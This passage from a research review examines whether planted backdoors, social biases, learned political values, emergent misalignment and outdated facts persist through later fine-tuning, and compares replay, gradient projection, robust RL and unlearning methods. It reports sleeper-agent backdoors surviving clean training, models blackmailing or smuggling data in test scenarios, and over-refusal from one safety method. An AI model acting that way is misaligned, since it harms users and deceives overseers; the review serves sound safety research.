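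| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 100 or more examples against the behaviour | Below 30% |

Souly and colleagues suggest that model size and training method may explain why their results differ from those of *Sleeper Agents*. That paper found more persistence in larger models, and it used reinforcement learning and hidden reasoning, whereas Souly and colleagues' removal tests used only supervised training. They also suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service changes relatively few weights, which may make a backdoor easier to overwrite. Other evidence on size is mixed. Survival rose steeply with size in Hu and colleagues' models, but in Zhan and colleagues' main test it was highest in the middle-sized model.

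Backdoors planted in pretraining and in fine-tuning have each survived later training in some experiments and disappeared in others, so the stage of planting does not determine survival either. Trigger type clearly matters, since the single-attempt rates of Hu and colleagues' two triggers differed by a factor of nearly 30 on models of the same size with the same later training. Changing the form of the planted documents also reduced the ordinary trigger's 32-attempt rate at 4 billion weights from 92.7% to 3.2%.

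The content of the later training data probably explains more of the conflict between these results than the stage at which the behaviour was planted. Training that contradicts a planted behaviour has often removed it. English answers to German questions worked against the language switch, and refusals worked against harmful compliance in Zhang and colleagues' models. But nothing in their SFT or DPO data taught the models not to write gibberish after a trigger. The main exception is the adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents*, which targeted the bad behaviour and still failed to remove it reliably.

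### From planted faults to accidental ones

Backdoor experiments show that a model can keep a fault through several rounds of clean training while scoring normally on ordinary tests, but they can't show how common such faults are. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* likewise notes that *Sleeper Agents* does not show that models become deceptive on their own.

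Planted behaviours are also unusual because researchers typically train them in with many examples of one narrow response. Hu and colleagues note that their results cover only a fixed command. An accidental bias is more diffuse and may share weights with useful skills, which could make it harder or easier to remove. It also tends to show up on everyday prompts, where later training can act on it. The RL results therefore apply best to accidental faults that appear only in rare situations. If a customer-service model gives wrong safety advice about one discontinued kettle, and no training prompt mentions that kettle, RL applies as little pressure to correct the advice as it does to remove a backdoor.

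The planted preference in Zhang and colleagues' study is the closest match to an accidental fault, because it had no trigger and affected anyone who asked about the relevant products or facts. It survived both SFT and DPO.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own models and check which ones remain at the end of training. This would measure retention in the developer's own training process instead of in a small laboratory model. If the harmless backdoors survived, the developer would know that they can't rely on the process to remove inherited faults. If the backdoors disappeared, an accidental fault with a different origin might still remain.

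## Social bias, learned values and outdated facts

Social biases, opinions and outdated facts, unlike planted backdoors, come from ordinary data, often from several stages of training, and nobody has a complete list of the prompts that bring them out. The evidence on whether they survive an update is therefore less direct than for backdoors, and some of it comes from experiments that did not update a model.

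### Bias from pretraining

The bias transfer hypothesis is that the social biases a model learns in pretraining also appear in its behaviour after developers adapt it to a task. Steed and colleagues named the hypothesis in 2022, but their results went against it. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues report that most early studies found little relation between a model's bias before fine-tuning and its bias on a task afterwards. Jin and colleagues (2021), however, found that bias did carry over, and that reducing it in the pretrained model made the fine-tuned model fairer.

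The negative findings are not very reassuring, because most came from masked language models such as BERT, which fill in missing words and are very small by current standards. The studies also tended to measure bias one way before fine-tuning and another way after. Cao and colleagues, for instance, compared the probabilities of stereotyped sentences in one dataset with a classifier's output on text from another. Two measures that track different things can be uncorrelated even if the bias has transferred in full.

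Sivakumar and colleagues, at Apple, used the same measure throughout. They gave models sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which occupation the pronoun referred to. The bias for an occupation $o$ is

$$b_o = P(\text{model picks } o \mid \text{male pronoun}) - P(\text{model picks } o \mid \text{female pronoun})$$

so a positive value means that the model associates the job with men. Across 40 occupations and four models with 7 to 70 billion weights, the biases in the models' raw word predictions correlated at 0.94 or more with the biases in their answers to prompts. In a separate question-answering test, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age but could be as low as 0.42 for nationality.

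Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so these results show that a bias in the weights reaches the user, but not whether it would survive fine-tuning. Only one comparison in the study is relevant to that question. For two models, the team compared the base version with the version its developer had trained to follow instructions. The average size of the bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 points in Mistral 7B and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon 40B, and the correlations between the two versions were 0.99 and 0.98, respectively.

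A high correlation means that the same jobs lean the same way, but it would stay at 1 even if training halved every bias. When the team prompted Llama 3 70B, its average bias fell from 22.0 to 9.9 points while the correlation was still 0.94. The average size of the bias is a better guide to how much remains, and by that measure the two instruction-tuned models kept most of theirs.

In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a LoRA adapter to reduce stereotyping in a base model, then loaded the same adapter into the instruction-tuned version. As in Süalp and Rezaei's bias test, the score is the share of cases in which the model prefers the stereotyped sentence, and 50% is ideal.

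| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version | Instruction-tuned, with the base model's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 65.2% | 65.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.7% | 66.0% | 50.8% |

The first two columns are the most direct evidence of persistence, since instruction training hardly changed the overall score. Scores in single categories changed more. For example, Llama's gender score fell from 75.3% to 68.2%, while Mistral's rose from 69.8% to 72.2%.

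The last column suggests that the bias is also in much the same place in both versions, because a correction fitted to one works on the other. Liu and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that pretraining sets the bias and that ordinary fine-tuning cannot change it. Their method also trains the model on sentences that contradict the stereotypes, so the adapter may add an opposing tendency that would work on many related models, even if the original bias had changed.

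They also expect that models fine-tuned from a debiased base will be essentially unbiased, which would save developers a great deal of work. But the experiment added the correction after instruction training:

$$W = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta_{\text{instruction}} + \Delta_{\text{debias}}$$

Fine-tuning from $W_{\text{base}} + \Delta_{\text{debias}}$ would produce a different $\Delta_{\text{instruction}}$, which could undo the debiasing or introduce a new bias from skewed data, as Lee and colleagues saw in image classifiers.

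### Which stage sets a model's values

A model also takes positions on questions that have no agreed answer, and here the later stages of training matter more. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed these positions from checkpoint to checkpoint. They put 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. The drift for a stance $s$ on a topic $T$ between checkpoints $t$ and $t'$ is the change in its average probability:

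$$M_s(t,t') = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

Supervised fine-tuning changed these values quickly. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and the probability had nearly peaked after 9% of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 0.15. These results match the datasets, since about 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so choosing between them for that purpose can also affect a model's political attitudes.

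Preference training, the next stage, usually changed the values much less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift on two popular preference datasets as minimal, which is accurate for most of the reported cases. On climate change, however, SimPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27 and PPO raised it by 0.20. Both shifts were larger than the one that training on Alpaca had caused in the small Llama model on immigration.

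They explain the generally small effect by the data. In DPO, a training step on a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ moves the weights in the direction

$$\Delta\theta \propto \nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$$

If both answers support immigration and differ only in tone or length, the first gradient pushes the model towards support, the second pushes it away, and the two largely cancel out. Most pairs in the standard datasets are like this.

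To test the explanation, Bhatia and colleagues created a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer that supports a position and one that opposes it. DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 when the supportive answers were preferred, but moved the model only part of the way towards opposition when the opposing answers were preferred. PPO barely moved the model in either direction. They attribute this to PPO's KL penalty, and weakening the penalty allowed more drift. So even a dataset that contradicts an inherited attitude may fail to shift it if the penalty is strong enough.

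Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar pattern in much larger models. In June 2026, the company's interpretability team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the released models, which had also been through the rest of the training. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, refusals, cheating on a programming task and behaviour on 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The two sets of scores were "remarkably similar".

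The team did not expect this result and warns against applying it to other model families or to future versions of Gemini. The comparison also cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of SFT, because the two versions share the same pretraining and SFT. Still, it suggests that developers can't rely on later stages to remove what SFT introduced.

Neither study shows that RL generally leaves values unchanged, and the goblin habit in OpenAI's models began with a reward. Further SFT can also remove values set by SFT. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) found in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* that harmless later training could erase a trained alignment behaviour while leaving the model's abilities intact.

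### Traits inherited from an earlier model's answers

Although SFT sets much of a model's behaviour, deleting the examples that show a fault often doesn't stop it from passing to the next version. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* explains why. The team studied traits that nobody had deliberately introduced, including a tendency to doubt that the year is 2026 and a tendency to blackmail people in a contrived test scenario.

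They trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data. The resulting model showed both traits when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but mostly didn't when the answers were the original ones from Olmo's training data, which other models had written. Since the prompts were the same, the difference must have come from the answers.

The team then looked for the examples responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, one of the answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with the Olmo ones removed the doubts about the year, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The team found the same contrast for blackmail with 540 role-playing prompts. It thinks a replacement answer shows the new model how to respond, whereas after deletion the model picks up related behaviour from the remaining examples.

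This differs somewhat from the subliminal learning that Cloud and colleagues found, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not share starting weights. The team has not identified which features of the data carry the traits. The blackmail result is harder to interpret than the date result, because almost every other set of answers that the team swapped or deleted also affected blackmail. The date result, though, is discouraging for a company that writes its training data with its previous model. A search for the visible fault would have found the right examples, but deleting them would have had almost no effect.

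### Misalignment after narrow training

Emergent misalignment is a more serious unplanned fault, in which a model trained on something narrow, like insecure code, starts giving harmful answers in other areas. The main question for later updates is whether it persists.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on reckless and sensible answers to the same 6,000 financial questions. Throughout each phase, they asked successive checkpoints eight harmless questions and counted the answers that were coherent but harmful. Training on the reckless answers made the model misaligned, but about 40 sensible answers were enough to sharply reduce the rate of harmful ones. The model stayed aligned when they trained it on the reckless answers again, so the brief training on sensible answers appeared to have made it immune to them.

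The realigned model's apparent immunity was mostly an artefact of the data, in which the sensible answers were much longer than the reckless ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again, and a similar pattern appeared with medical advice. They did not establish why length mattered, but longer answers contain more tokens to train on, so the model may simply have received more training in the good phase. The paper is also unclear about how fast the repair works once the lengths are matched. According to the abstract, rapid realignment largely disappeared, but the caption to the corrected results still describes realignment soon afterwards.

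Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how often the fault appears. They trained two versions of each of 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion weights, one on insecure code and the other on secure code. They counted a model as misaligned only if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the other. Two models, each with more than 200 billion weights, met that standard in both of two runs. Three more met it in one run.

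Misalignment also tended to appear late in training. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before it showed any significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, the developer could have stopped at a checkpoint that had learned at least 90% of the task and still passed the test.

The misalignment caused by reckless medical advice was much harder to contain. Training on this advice made all 12 models misaligned, and no checkpoint kept 90% of the task performance without also being misaligned. The questions in the misalignment test are about harm and safety, so bad medical advice is close to what the test measures. This may also be why Rao and colleagues could misalign a 14-billion-parameter model with financial advice, although insecure code seldom misaligns models of that size.

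Early stopping may hide some of the problem. A checkpoint passed if it did not differ statistically significantly from the secure version, which does not prove that the two behaved the same. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, so the fault was apparently present in that model before the ordinary test could detect it.

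Schreiber and Goldstein tested when misalignment begins. Rao and colleagues tested whether good answers to the same questions remove it, but a developer could provide those only after finding the fault. Neither study tested whether an ordinary update on another subject, which is a weaker treatment, removes misalignment, and that question matters most for continual fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues found that misaligned models drift back towards normal on benign data, but also that a little harmful training can quickly restore the misalignment. The safest conclusion is that the behaviour is fairly easy to switch on and off, and that its absence after one update is weak evidence of how the model will respond to the next.

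Some of the pattern may predate the narrow training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared misaligned models with the pretrained models they came from, question by question. On two large sets of questions, the harmlessness scores of the two versions were weakly correlated, at about 0.30 on average. The pretrained models' scores therefore account for roughly 9% of the variation in the misaligned models' scores across questions.

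### Why a model gives an old answer after learning a new one

Training a model on a new fact raises the probability of the new answer without deleting the outdated fact. The model keeps giving the old answer as long as that answer is more probable than the new one.

Suppose Silva chaired a shipping company until 2021, when Okafor took over. The table gives invented scores for the two names after an update. Each score is an average log-probability per token, so a score closer to zero means a more likely answer.

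| Question | Silva | Okafor | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the chair? | −1.2 | −1.6 | Okafor |
| As of 2023, who was the chair? | −1.9 | −0.9 | Okafor |
| As of 2015, who was the chair? | −0.7 | −2.8 | Silva |

Suppose Okafor's score on the first question was −2.6 before the update. It has since risen by one point, which makes each token of the name about 2.7 times as likely. A developer watching the training loss would conclude that the model had learned the fact, and the second row shows that in a sense it has, but the model still answers the plain question with Silva.

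Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, call this parametric temporal conflict. For a question $q$ and a cue $c$ that supplies a date, the definition has two conditions:

$$P(a_{\text{old}}\mid q) > P(a_{\text{new}}\mid q), \qquad P(a_{\text{new}}\mid q,c) \gg P(a_{\text{old}}\mid q,c)$$

They add a filter to exclude cases in which the model does not know the new fact. With the date supplied, the new answer must score at least −3, or about 5% probability per token. Okafor's −0.9 passes. A score of −4 would count as missing knowledge, and the developer would need to teach the model the fact rather than get it to use what it already knows.

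The team collected 8,746 changes of office from Wikidata, covering heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. They tested four base models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. Each gave the old name a higher score in 53–54% of cases.

| Model | Cases that pass the filter | Conflict among those cases | New answer restored by a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.2% | 4.1% | 61% |
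| Qwen 2.5 7B | – | 7.1% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | – | 8.5% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.1% | 10.3% | 81% |

Conflict therefore occurs, but it explains only a minority of outdated answers. Llama had 596 such cases, about one in eight of the cases where it favoured the old name, and the smallest model had 101, about one in fifty. In the rest, the new fact was too weak to pass the filter or the date did not elicit it. The rate was higher in the larger models, but they also differ in training data and cutoff date, so size may not be the cause.

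The last column shows results with a short date placed before the plain question. An instruction to give the most up-to-date answer worked much less well, restoring the new name in only 15–42% of cases. Naming the year may help less with a model that treats the date as doubtful, as Gemini did.

Hossain and colleagues also looked for the conflict inside the models. They ran each question with and without the date, then copied one layer's internal values at the last prompt token from the dated run into the undated one. At the most effective layer, this switched the answer to the new name in 72–85% of cases. They then added one fixed direction, calculated from the average effect of a date, to the internal values. This switched 29–62% of answers, compared with 18–31% for a random direction of the same length. The network contained the new fact, but the undated question did not elicit it.

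Finding these cases without already knowing the right answer is much harder. A classifier trained on the internal values scored between 0.47 and 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A list made for one model would not help much with another, since only 6 of the 1,287 facts that caused a conflict in at least one of the four models did so in all of them.

The study compared the probabilities of two given names. When the models wrote freely, they often failed to produce a name, and no intervention reliably made them produce the new one. The study tested base models without any later fine-tuning, so it shows that an old and a new fact can coexist in the weights but does not measure how often both remain after an update. Zheng and colleagues recovered invented facts after apparent forgetting, which makes it likely that updates can leave both in place.

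### Facts that should stay

An update that erased Silva from the model would correct its answer to the first question in the table but break its answer to the third. The old fact is still the right answer about 2015, and is a fault only when the model gives it in response to an undated question. Similarly, a customer who bought a kettle before a company cut its refund limit from 60 days to 30 may still have 60 days, so the model needs both limits and the date of the change.

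Newer information in the prompt can cause a model to give wrong answers about the past to questions it would otherwise answer correctly, without any change to its weights. Özer and Yıldız (2025), in *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, asked models dated questions, such as which team a basketball player belonged to in 2014, and supplied the player's Wikipedia page. On questions that Llama 3.1 70B had answered correctly without any page, its accuracy was 83% with a page from about the right year and 76% with the latest page.

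Protective methods treat the two uses of an old fact the same way. If the replay buffer contains last year's undated question with Silva as the answer, replay strengthens the association that the update is meant to weaken. Deleting the example avoids that but also removes some of the support for the historical fact. A developer could instead rewrite it as a question about 2015 and add the undated question with Okafor as the answer. This resembles Google DeepMind's experiment, in which replacing answers worked and deleting prompts did not, although that experiment concerned a habit of doubting the date rather than the facts themselves.

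## Keeping safety training while removing faults

If a developer drops a protective method because it has preserved a fault, later updates can erode the model's safety training along with the fault.

### Safety training is also forgotten

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, trained a Llama 2 base model with 7 billion weights on pairs of tasks, one for safety and one for ability, in both orders. The safety tasks included recognising toxic statements and answering questions that invite stereotyped answers. The ability tasks were science and common-sense questions. In all nine pairings, the model forgot more of the safety task when it was trained first than of the ability task when the order was reversed. The gap was widest for the stereotype questions, where accuracy fell by 43 points after training on science questions. In the reverse order, accuracy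 on the science questions fell by only one point. Part of the 43-point drop may come from a change in answering habits, since the right response to many stereotype questions is "can't answer", which is rarely correct for science questions.

The loss was also uneven across groups. In the worst case, accuracy at recognising toxic statements about one group fell about 10 points more than the average for all groups. Accuracy fell most for statements about Muslims, whichever ability task came second. An update can therefore create a social bias by protecting some groups less than others, which an average safety score would not show. Retraining on as little as 5% of the safety data restored most of the lost accuracy.

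Protective methods can prevent much of this damage. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, trained Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned it on maths, sentiment or code. They compared ordinary SFT with six protective methods. They also tested some of these on new data in which 10% of the examples were harmful. These are the results for maths, where "harmful answers" means the share of harmful requests that received one:

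| Method | Harmful answers, clean data | Harmful answers, 10% harmful data | Maths score, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 66.0% | 76.7% | 24.8% |
| EWC | 44.8% | – | 23.8% |
| Merging weights (MagMax) | 16.0% | – | 22.8% |
| Matching the old model's internal values (LwF) | 2.7% | 2.7% | 20.4% |
| Gradient projection (A-GEM) | 0.9% | 16.6% | 22.6% |
| Replay of refusals with the old model's scores (DER) | 0.5% | 2.3% | 22.0% |
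| Replay with an unlearning step (Refresh) | 0.2% | – | 22.0% |

DER was the most reliable method. It stores a few hundred harmful requests, along with the safe model's raw scores for every possible next token at each point in the refusal, and trains the updated model to reproduce those scores. Its rate of harmful answers was 4.8% when 30% of the data was harmful, while LwF's rate was already 56% when 20% was harmful. LwF's rates for clean data and for 10% harmful data are identical on all three tasks, so one set may be a copying error.

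The drawback of DER was over-refusal. After training on the partly harmful maths data, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% for ordinary SFT and 3.0% for LwF. The comparison doesn't include the model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether DER preserved an existing tendency to refuse too much or added to it.

A developer can limit over-refusal by adding fewer safety examples and choosing them well. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions. Refusals of harmful requests worked better than other kinds of safe answer, especially when they covered many types of harm. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average harmfulness score was 2.37 with no safety examples, 1.84 with 100 random ones and 1.39 with 100 carefully chosen refusals.

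That last figure is a reduction of 41%, which the abstract says took 0.05% additional data, but 100 examples added to 20,000 is 0.5%. The result also comes from a single run of one selection method, which did slightly worse with 150 examples than with 100. Another method, averaged over several runs, achieved a reduction of 33% with 100 examples. With 1,000 examples, careful selection made little difference, and over-refusal had increased.

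### The timing of replay

Removing a fault can damage a model's abilities, and repairing the abilities can bring the fault back. In scenarios that tempt a model to commit murder or smuggle out data, Qwen3-32B misbehaved in roughly 40–46% of trials. De la Fuente and Conmy trained it on about 10,000 answers from Claude that applied a philosophy of impermanence, which is meant to reduce self-interested behaviour. Misbehaviour fell to about 2%, but accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 70% to 48%.

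They then added replay, in the form of 2,956 answers that the original Qwen model had given to unrelated everyday prompts.

| Training | GPQA accuracy | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 40–46% |
| Philosophy training only | 48% | about 2% |
| Replay mixed in from the start | 69% | 4% |
| Replay added afterwards | 71% | 41% |

The last two rows come from separate series of runs, so the exact size of the gap means little, but its direction is clear. Replay restored the model's ability in both cases. When replay came after training on the new behaviour, the training data no longer supported that behaviour, and the old misbehaviour returned.

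This helps explain when replay preserves a fault. Cui and colleagues' backdoor survived replay of clean examples, but nothing in their later training counteracted it. Here the replayed answers came from a model that had the fault, yet the fault did not return as long as training against it continued alongside the replay.

When the replayed answers to the same everyday prompts came from Claude Sonnet, misbehaviour stayed near zero but GPQA accuracy was only 39%. Preserving the model's reasoning apparently required examples in its own style.

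Even a successful correction may not survive the next update. De la Fuente and Conmy gave two published versions of the model another round of harmless training. One had learned the philosophy only through SFT, while the other had first been midtrained on synthetic documents about it. At the worst point, the SFT-only version had lost 88% of the improvement and the midtrained version 39%. These are single runs, but the gap is large. In another comparison, continuing to train the same LoRA adapter eroded the behaviour more than starting a new adapter or training all the weights.

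### Ways to be selective

Suppose the appliance company wants its customer-service model to keep refusing dangerous requests but stop promising 60-day refunds. Its options differ mainly in what the company must already know about the fault.

| Approach | What the developer must know about the fault | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering replay data | What it looks like in text | Reviewing the data |
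| Choosing new examples by gradient | Nothing | About 51% more computing |
| Protecting only listed behaviours | Nothing, but the list must cover everything worth keeping | Losses in whatever is not listed |
| Training against the fault | Prompts that bring it out, and better answers | Writing the answers; possible loss of ability |
| Unlearning | Examples of the unwanted answers | Damage to related knowledge |
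| Returning to an earlier checkpoint | When it first appeared | Improvements made since |

Filtering is easy when the fault is easy to recognise, such as a 60-day refund. But Google DeepMind's experiments with inherited traits suggest that the company would do better to correct the conversations containing the fault than to delete them.

**Choosing examples by gradient** needs no safety data. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found that training examples with large gradients do the most damage to safety. Their method discards examples with unusually high or low loss, then trains on the 20% of each batch whose gradient lengths are closest to the median. They fine-tuned three models on four harmless tasks in turn and measured how often each model gave harmful answers, averaged over the four stages.

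| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Medium gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

The KL penalty barely helped, so using a protective method is no guarantee that it protects safety. A stronger penalty might have done more.

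When the aim is to remove faults, a filter that drops examples with large gradients would tend to discard the corrections. Gradients tend to be large when the model's own answer is far from the one in the training data, as when an example gives the refund period as 30 days and the model is confident that it is 60. Bach and colleagues did not test whether this happens. De la Fuente and Conmy provide some reassurance, because they ignored the 5% of Claude's tokens that Qwen found least likely and still brought misbehaviour down to 4%. But ignoring 5% of tokens is much milder than discarding four fifths of the examples.

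**Protecting only listed behaviours** sounds like the ideal solution, and A-GEM comes close to it. It stores examples of the behaviour to protect, here refusals, and calculates their gradient $g_{\text{safe}}$. If a step on the new data would make refusals less likely, it removes the part of the new gradient $g$ that conflicts with them:

$$g' = g - \frac{g\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{safe}} \qquad \text{if } g\cdot g_{\text{safe}} < 0$$

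Everything else remains free to change. But the correction also affects any fault B whose gradient overlaps with that of the refusals:

$$g'\cdot g_B = g\cdot g_B - \frac{(g\cdot g_{\text{safe}})(g_{\text{safe}}\cdot g_B)}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}$$

Suppose the gradients for the new data, the refusals and the fault all have length 1. The new-data gradient has a cosine of −0.2 with the refusal gradient and −0.05 with the fault gradient, and the refusal and fault gradients have a cosine of 0.5. Training on the new data would weaken the fault without the correction. The correction changes the dot product of the new-data and fault gradients to −0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the same data strengthens the fault. A habit of refusing harmless requests is a likely example of a fault that overlaps with refusals in this way.

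Lists are also incomplete. If the company lists refusals but forgets that the model should ask for proof of identity before discussing an order, nothing protects that behaviour.

A developer can instead make the listed behaviour sturdier when first training it, so that later updates need no special protection. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, propose a form of RL called FRPO. It looks for a model $\pi$ that would still earn a high reward after any later update that leaves it within a KL divergence of $\rho$:

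$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{Q:\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|\pi)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

Nobody can try every possible update $Q$, but the inner problem has an exact solution. Apart from the usual KL penalty, training then maximises

$$-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\right]$$

where a smaller $\lambda$ guards against larger updates. Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.8 on a harmful request, while another earns 1 in 80% of its answers and 0 in the rest. Ordinary RL rates them equally, because both average 0.8. With $\lambda = 0.2$, FRPO gives the consistent model 0.80 and the other 0.32. The second model already produces some bad answers, and a small update could make them common.

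In tests on Mistral and Qwen models, FRPO preserved refusals better than GRPO through later training on general instructions and maths. In a test of maths ability, models trained with each method scored 73%. After training on code, the GRPO model fell to 42%, while the best FRPO model fell only to 65%, with almost the same coding score. The best FRPO model came from one of seven settings of $\lambda$, all of which beat GRPO.

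These tests did not cover fault removal, and FRPO could make the problem worse because it strengthens whatever the reward favours. If OpenAI had used it with the reward that encouraged goblins, that behaviour would probably have been harder to remove.

**Training against the fault** has the best record when the developer knows what to target. It greatly weakened Souly and colleagues' planted language switch, although it failed in *Sleeper Agents*. When de la Fuente and Conmy had Qwen write the philosophy answers itself, misbehaviour fell to 12% and GPQA accuracy was 61%. Answers from another model reduced misbehaviour further, to 2%, but did more damage, leaving accuracy at 48%.

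**Returning to an earlier checkpoint** removes a fault completely if that checkpoint never had it. This does not help with faults from pretraining, which every later checkpoint shares. The company also needs a test that can find the fault in old versions. If it updates its model often, it may have to discard many updates, and the fault may come back if it repeats them with the same data.

### Unlearning

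Unlearning starts from examples of the unwanted answers and makes them less likely. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, g_B$$

By the first-order rule, the loss on the fault rises by about $\eta\lVert g_B\rVert^2$, as intended. But the loss on any other behaviour C changes too:

$$\Delta L_C \approx \eta\, g_B\cdot g_C$$

The gradient for a correct answer about a 60-day warranty probably overlaps with the gradient for the 60-day refund answer, so unlearning one damages the other. Many methods therefore also train on a set of examples to retain, and developers must decide which examples to include.

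Making a model forget a wrong answer does not teach it the right one. *RESTOR* trains a model on false facts about 50 people, places or other entities, applies unlearning, and then checks whether the model's original knowledge returns. Even a method that restored that knowledge perfectly would not solve the refund problem, because the original knowledge is the fault in that case. The company would still have to teach the model the 30-day limit.

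### Whether the removal lasts

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can bring back content it had unlearned, an effect called benign relearning. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that this risk depends less on the data's topic than earlier research suggested. They point out that the earlier comparison used datasets of different sizes, so some models received more training than others. When every model was trained for the same number of steps, text related to the unlearned content had little advantage over unrelated text. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless Latin filler brought back about as much of the forgotten book passages as text about the character did.

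They then tested whether sentence form matters more. They started with a Llama 2 chat model that had learned about 200 invented authors, and used three methods to make it unlearn ten of them. To see whether it could name those authors again, they fine-tuned it on one of two harmless datasets:

- other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born
- questions asking for the names of different authors, in the same form as the test questions

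The questions about different authors revived more of the forgotten names with all three methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the name questions restored the missing names within a few updates, while the other questions about the forgotten authors restored none, even though their answers contained those names. SCRUB, which suppressed the names soonest, was also especially easy to reverse.

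This is a problem for continual fine-tuning because successive updates often use the same format. A question about how long a coffee machine's warranty lasts has nearly the same form as one about how long a customer has to return a kettle. The next product update could therefore bring back the 60-day refund answer, even if it doesn't mention refunds.

Yoon and colleagues propose paraphrasing the unwanted examples into many sentence forms before unlearning them. This reduced relearning, made forgetting faster and did less damage to the model's other abilities. The result fits Huang and colleagues' finding that safety training lasts longer when the refusals are varied.

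A forgotten fact can return during the same update that seemed to remove it. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), researchers trained a model on two sets of invented facts and then only on new ones. Recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered as training on the same new facts continued, and then declined again, more slowly. In a pretrained language model, the recovery occurred only when the subjects of the new facts gave no clue to the answers. A developer who tested at the low point would have wrongly concluded that the old facts were gone.

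Newer facts can also hide older ones. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a model that learned facts as repeated statements over twenty rounds. For some of these facts, the model answered every test question wrong. In 69% of those wrong answers, it used content from a fact it learned later. The older facts may therefore have been suppressed rather than erased.

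Researchers at Microsoft and UMass recovered supposedly forgotten training facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). This is the highest rate they found, so it shows how badly removal can fail but doesn't indicate how often it fails.

### Many removals in a row

A company that keeps its model in use for years will have many faults to remove, and the side effects can add up. If each removal raised the loss on some useful answer by 0.002, the change would be too small to detect in testing, but after 300 removals the loss would be 0.6 higher and the answer about 45% less likely. If each removal instead raised or lowered the loss at random by the same amount, the changes would mostly cancel out, and the typical total change would be only about 0.035. Removals of similar faults are more likely to change the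 loss in the same direction.

FIT, a continual unlearning method, is designed for long series of removal requests, up to 300. CURaTE instead filters outside the model's weights. Because the filter does not change the model, repeated removals cannot accumulate damage in it, and later fine-tuning cannot undo them by changing the weights.

The filter has to recognise every request that would bring out the fault, however the user phrases it. That is feasible for a private address or a dangerous recipe, but much harder for a condescending tone that could appear in any answer. The fault also remains in the weights, so anyone who runs the model without the filter will still encounter it, and a new version trained from those weights may have it too.

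## Measuring how much unwanted behaviour was kept

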